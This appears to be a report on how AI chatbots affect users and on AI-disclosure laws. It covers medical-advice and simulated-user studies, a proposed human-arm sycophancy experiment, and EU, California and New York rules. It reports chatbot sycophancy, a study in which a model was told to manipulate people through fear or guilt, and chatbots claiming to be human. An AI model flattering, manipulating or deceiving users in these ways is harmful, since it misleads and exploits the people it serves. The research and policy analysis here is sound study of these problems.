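There is some evidence that ratings favor sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined pairs of replies used to train models on human preferences. Among replies to requests for advice, 38 percent of the preferred ones contained validation, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training could amplify it.

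### Good answers that people could not use

The largest gap between how a model performs alone and how people perform when using it comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

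When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

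The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions that people finally listed were only slightly more accurate.

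Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be correct. The gap was much smaller for the choice of care, which allowed only one answer. People who are really ill might also describe their symptoms more carefully than people imagining an illness.

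The study shows that a model's knowledge may not reach its users, but it does not isolate the effect of believing one is talking to an AI, because everyone who used a chatbot knew it was an AI. They might have described their symptoms more fully, or followed the suggestions more often, if they had thought a doctor was replying.

User interaction can also shrink the difference between models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 exam questions into conversations. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than a small Llama model when each answered alone. The advantage fell to 9 points when people used the models to answer the questions, and to 5 points when they first tried each question themselves. Users sometimes left out information GPT-4o needed, and sometimes caught the Llama model's mistakes.

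### The case for testing models alone

Model-only tests are cheap, repeatable and fast. AnthroBench, for example, is fully automated, so a developer can run it on each candidate version and compare the results. Human studies go out of date more quickly. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 but published in February 2026, after developers had released much stronger models.

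Tests without people can also cover situations that would be unethical or impractical to study with real users. A tester can send a model messages from an invented user who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, without putting anyone at risk. If a dangerous reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 2,000 people would probably miss it, while an automated test could run 100,000 conversations.

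Content scores could predict harm well if belief makes little difference to the effect of the words. The flattery experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues give this some support, because an AI label reduced trust but did not detectably weaken flattery's influence. If so, a developer could measure d once with human participants and multiply it by each new model's rate of sycophantic replies.

This shortcut also assumes that sycophantic replies from different models have about the same effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives reason to doubt such assumptions. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policies, investments or food supplements. One version had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals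 to fear or guilt, and the other had only the goal of persuading.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or persuaded them to sign a petition or donate money. In the investment conversations, the first version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, so the link between tactics and influence depends on the subject.

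The study may have missed an effect of the tactics on policy views, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails. Counting tactics is therefore still useful, but it is a poor substitute for measuring influence.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to behave like a person using the product. If simulated users responded as real ones do, developers could get much of the information a human study provides at the speed of a model-only test.

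Simulated users have so far been unreliable substitutes for people. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too uniform; in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Their accuracy at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to people's accuracy.

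Two studies of customer service tasks found problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, which is a particular problem for research on flattery. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so relying on simulations could hide problems that affect those groups.

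A simulated user's messages can sound human and still contain more relevant detail than a real user would provide. When raters read conversations from AnthroBench, they gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the models it was talking to 3.47. These ratings show that the messages were convincing, but they don't measure whether a real user would have given as much relevant detail.

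Simulators can improve with data from real people. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their collection of conversations, which raised the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions it had not seen. The best use of a simulator may therefore be to extend a human study to more questions, once the simulator has been checked against that study.

The effect of belief is harder to simulate. A model told that its partner is an AI can write what a person might write in that situation, but researchers would have to run the experiment with people to know whether they would respond that way.

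### An evaluation with human arms

A developer could measure all four missing quantities by adding groups of human participants, or *arms*, to a model-only test. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new model's sycophancy makes people less willing to repair their relationships than the sycophancy of the model it would replace does.

Each participant first describes a real, unresolved conflict and rates their willingness to repair the relationship. The developer then randomly assigns them to one of four arms, in which they discuss the conflict for ten minutes:

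| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 1,713 people | 1,713 people |
| Current model | 1,713 people | 1,713 people |

All four arms use the same reply delays and length limits to keep the human label believable. Participants agree beforehand that some of what they are told may be false, and learn the truth before they leave.

The main outcome is willingness to repair the relationship after the conversation. A week later, only participants in the AI-label arms also report whether they have apologized or made contact. By then, participants in the human-label arms know they talked to an AI, so their answers would no longer show the effect of the label. Participants also rate the replies, to test whether the higher-rated model does less harm.

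Not every participant owes an apology, so independent readers judge whether each one does, using the description of the conflict written before the conversation. The readers don't know which arm each participant was in. The developer can then check whether the new model discourages people from making apologies they owe or only reassures people who did nothing wrong.

As a belief check, participants describe their partner in their own words after the main outcome is measured, then rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that it was an AI. Everyone stays in the main analysis, whatever they answer.

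The developer sets an equivalence limit in advance, treating a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations between the models as too small to matter. This limit is about two fifths of the difference between flattering and critical replies in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' live conversations. A stricter limit would be better for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but halving it would require four times as many participants.

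*Sample size.* For an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test when the models are truly equal, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,713 people.

The comparison between the two AI-label arms therefore needs 3,426 people, and all four arms need 6,852. Because interactions are harder to estimate, the full experiment could only show that the label changes the difference between the models by less than about 0.14 standard deviations. Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the conversation would cut the required sample by about half if those ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.

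Half-hour sessions at $20 an hour, the rate the AnthroBench team paid, would cost about $34,000 for the two AI-label arms and $69,000 for all four, before fees and staff time. The full experiment would be smaller than the DeepMind study of manipulation.

Finally, the developer scores every transcript with the same automated judge that it uses in its model-only test. The scores show how often each model flatters real users, and whether it does so more when they think they are talking to an AI. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in sycophancy would give a rough estimate of d, but only if the two models differ clearly in sycophancy and in little else. Varying one model's sycophancy would give a better estimate.

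The developer doesn't need to run all four arms every time. For an ordinary release, it could compare the two models under the AI label in the real consumer interface, without the artificial delays. It could repeat the human-label arms once a year, or when a model's manner changes a lot. If the model-only scores correctly predict the human results over several releases, the developer could reasonably run even the AI-label arms less often.

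## What do rules requiring AI disclosure achieve?

Europe, California and New York now require *identity disclosure*, which means telling people they are dealing with an AI. The rules differ in who must be told and how often.

| Rule | Who must get a notice | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone to whom it is not obvious | By the first interaction | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
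| California, SB 243 | Companion users who could reasonably be misled, and all known minors | For minors, also every three hours | In force, but a new law deletes the part on minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Children using companions | Periodically in long conversations | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | All companion users | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | In force since 5 November 2025 |

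The European exception applies when the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (*Transparency obligations*). The European Commission interprets this narrowly in its guidelines, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry. A company cannot argue that users must have recognized its chatbot because everyone knows chatbots exist, and calling it an "assistant" is not enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Covington, a draft of the guidelines suggested that coding assistants for professional developers might count as obvious, while helpdesk chatbots might not.

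The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies only to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required these chatbots to remind every user every three hours that they were talking to an AI. The final law requires this reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, and it must also suggest a break.

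On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed the bill replacing the rules on minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives no separate date for deleting the old rules. If they are deleted on 1 January 2027, when California laws usually take effect, the state will have no special reminder rule for minors until July.

The rule in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) has no exception for cases where it is obvious that the companion is an AI, so a user who has talked to the same companion for a year must still get the notice.

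### What the rules are for

Lawmakers have given more than one reason for these notices. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the aim as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as reposted by Flack Broadcasting, puts the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use". People may also have a right to know who or what they are talking to, whatever they do with the information.

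Preventing deception is the easiest of these aims to test. Researchers can show the notice to a random half of users and ask everyone what they think they are talking to. The benefit depends on how many people would otherwise be wrong. An AI label on written policy messages gave most readers new information, but almost everyone in the British chatbot experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. The HeartBot study, in which a third of the women thought they had texted a human, supports the Commission's narrow reading of "obvious".

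A company that wants to rely on the exception could run this test on its own users. Even if 98 percent recognized the AI, 20,000 users in every million would not. The true number could be lower, because some wrong answers in surveys come from carelessness.

A right to know whether one is talking to an AI can justify requiring disclosure even if the disclosure changes nobody's behavior. Suppose a widow writes about her husband every evening for a month to someone she believes is a volunteer, then learns it was a program. She may feel wronged even if knowing would not have changed what she wrote or how much it comforted her.

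Experiments can show whether people understand a notice and whether they care who is writing to them. Some participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues clearly cared, because they chose to wait for a human who would read their words but not reply. But no experiment can settle whether a company owes people this information.

The right to know that one is talking to an AI justifies a clear notice at the start much better than it justifies repeated reminders. Someone who already knows that their companion is an AI learns nothing from being told again three hours later, so reminders need a different justification, such as reducing the chatbot's influence or the user's attachment to it.

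Label experiments can test that justification, and the results so far are discouraging. An EU-style label did not noticeably weaken a political chatbot's influence, but revealing the chatbot's instructions did. Warnings about sycophancy changed people's trust more than their judgments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose those people.

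People may stop paying attention to disclosures of a chatbot's purpose once they have seen many of them, and their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that supplies them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The Commission's guidelines already go slightly beyond identity by requiring AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for.

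### The cost when people would have assumed a human

A notice is most likely to change behavior when it corrects a mistaken belief. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, tested this on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who each got a sales call from either a human or a voice bot. When the bot did not say it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

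Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Identifying the bot later reduced the loss of sales. Companies covered by the EU rule cannot delay disclosure this way, because they must tell people they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, as McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains.

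Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar drawback in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Their partner was a human or a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people were told they were bots. Playing more rounds with a cooperative bot did not overcome the bias against it.

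Both experiments predate today's chatbots, and later tests have mostly found smaller negative effects from disclosure. The AI label on policy messages corrected most readers' beliefs about who wrote them without significantly reducing persuasion. The supposed human was more effective against COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but that result depends heavily on which participants the researchers excluded.

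Disclosure may work mainly by driving people away, an effect the later experiments could also miss because they paid people to take part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and they note that their design cannot show whether a label makes people avoid a chatbot altogether. A customer on a sales call can hang up. Suppose a notice makes half of a campaign's recipients leave at once and has no effect on the rest. The campaign loses half its influence, but an experiment that keeps everyone in the conversation would show no effect.

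Who is harmed also matters. In the cooperation game, both players lose when they stop cooperating. Lost sales hurt the company, but a customer who turns down a financial product may be no worse off.

The large drop in sales is also an argument for the rule. If customers refuse to buy once they know the caller is a bot, the caller's identity matters to their decision, and a company that hides it makes sales that those customers would have refused had they known.

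### Do repeated reminders help or hurt?

Many of the people who get New York's reminders already know that their companion is an AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accepts this in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, but argues that people start to treat a chatbot as if it had emotions even when they know what it is. On this view, a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. Bores's argument is about what people have in mind during a conversation, so a survey showing that every user could correctly identify the chatbot would not refute it. His argument also fits Nass and Moon's theory that people respond to social cues out of habit.

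In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued against relying on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. They point out that people form strong attachments to chatbots they know aren't human. They also think reminders could strengthen attachment, since some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding makes people feel closer.

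Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about people who are already isolated. Someone whose only support comes from a chatbot may feel even more alone when told that it isn't a person. Other researchers describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not human. In the most extreme cases, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

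The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the point about attachment, but it doesn't show whether attachment would have grown less with regular reminders.

The argument about confiding is weaker. On average, people seem to reveal about as much to machines as to humans, and a reminder may not make people confide more if they already know they are talking to a machine. The argument about isolated users is plausible, but people can be sad that a companion is an AI without being reminded of it. We also cannot tell from one tragic message what a reminder would have done.

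The closest direct test of disclosure rules is the experiment on flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a plain AI banner had no detectable effect. This is mild evidence against both large benefits and large harms for ordinary users. Participants had only one conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about lonely people who have spent months with an AI companion.

A better trial would randomly assign existing users of AI companions to four groups for several weeks. One group would get no reminders, one would get a suggestion to take a break, one would get a statement that the companion is not human, and one would get both messages. California's current reminder for minors combines the two messages, so even if it helps, the benefit might come entirely from the suggestion to take a break.

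Such a trial would need to be large to detect a rare harm. If 1 percent of lonely users who got no reminders had a serious crisis during the trial, and 1.5 percent of those who got reminders did, detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 7,700 people in each group. The researchers would also need to monitor participants closely and be ready to stop the trial early.

New York law requires companies to show users the reminders but leaves the exact wording open, so companies could compare different versions there. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders are phrased and on emotional dependence. They also want to know when to pause reminders, since a reminder that is harmless when someone is asking for a recipe might hurt someone who is describing a bereavement.

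Three-hour reminders may also miss many people who are becoming dependent. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night never talks long enough to get one. In New York that person would get one notice a day, and in California an adult who knows the companion is an AI might get none. European practice may become stricter, because the draft guidelines mentioned that some interactive systems might need periodic reminders. In *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, already recommends repeating the notice, especially for vulnerable groups.

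### Rules about what the chatbot writes

Newer laws for minors also restrict what the chatbot says. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits companies from giving minors a chatbot that suggests it is human or has human emotions, claims a personal relationship with them, or engages in "flattery or sycophancy". It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

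California's new law similarly requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, flattering children excessively, or encouraging them to rely on the companions for emotional support. By default, it also limits children to one hour per session and two hours per day. The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

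These restrictions can also make the notice more effective. A banner labeling a chatbot as AI may do little good if the chatbot claims to be a human student. Banning that claim changes the content, but it also helps users remember that they are talking to an AI.

There is better evidence for restricting relationship-seeking behavior than for adding reminders. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of an AI made people more interested in AI companionship than cold versions did. But all the participants were adults, so the result may not apply to children.

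Flattery will be harder to regulate because New York's law does not define it. *ELEPHANT* found that humans also sometimes validate the people they advise, so a rule against all validation would prohibit some ordinary kindness. California prohibits only praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which leaves room for kindness but gives companies less certainty about what is allowed. New York's attorney general can issue regulations to settle such questions, and would need to decide, for example, whether a chatbot may tell a 15-year-old that their poem is good.
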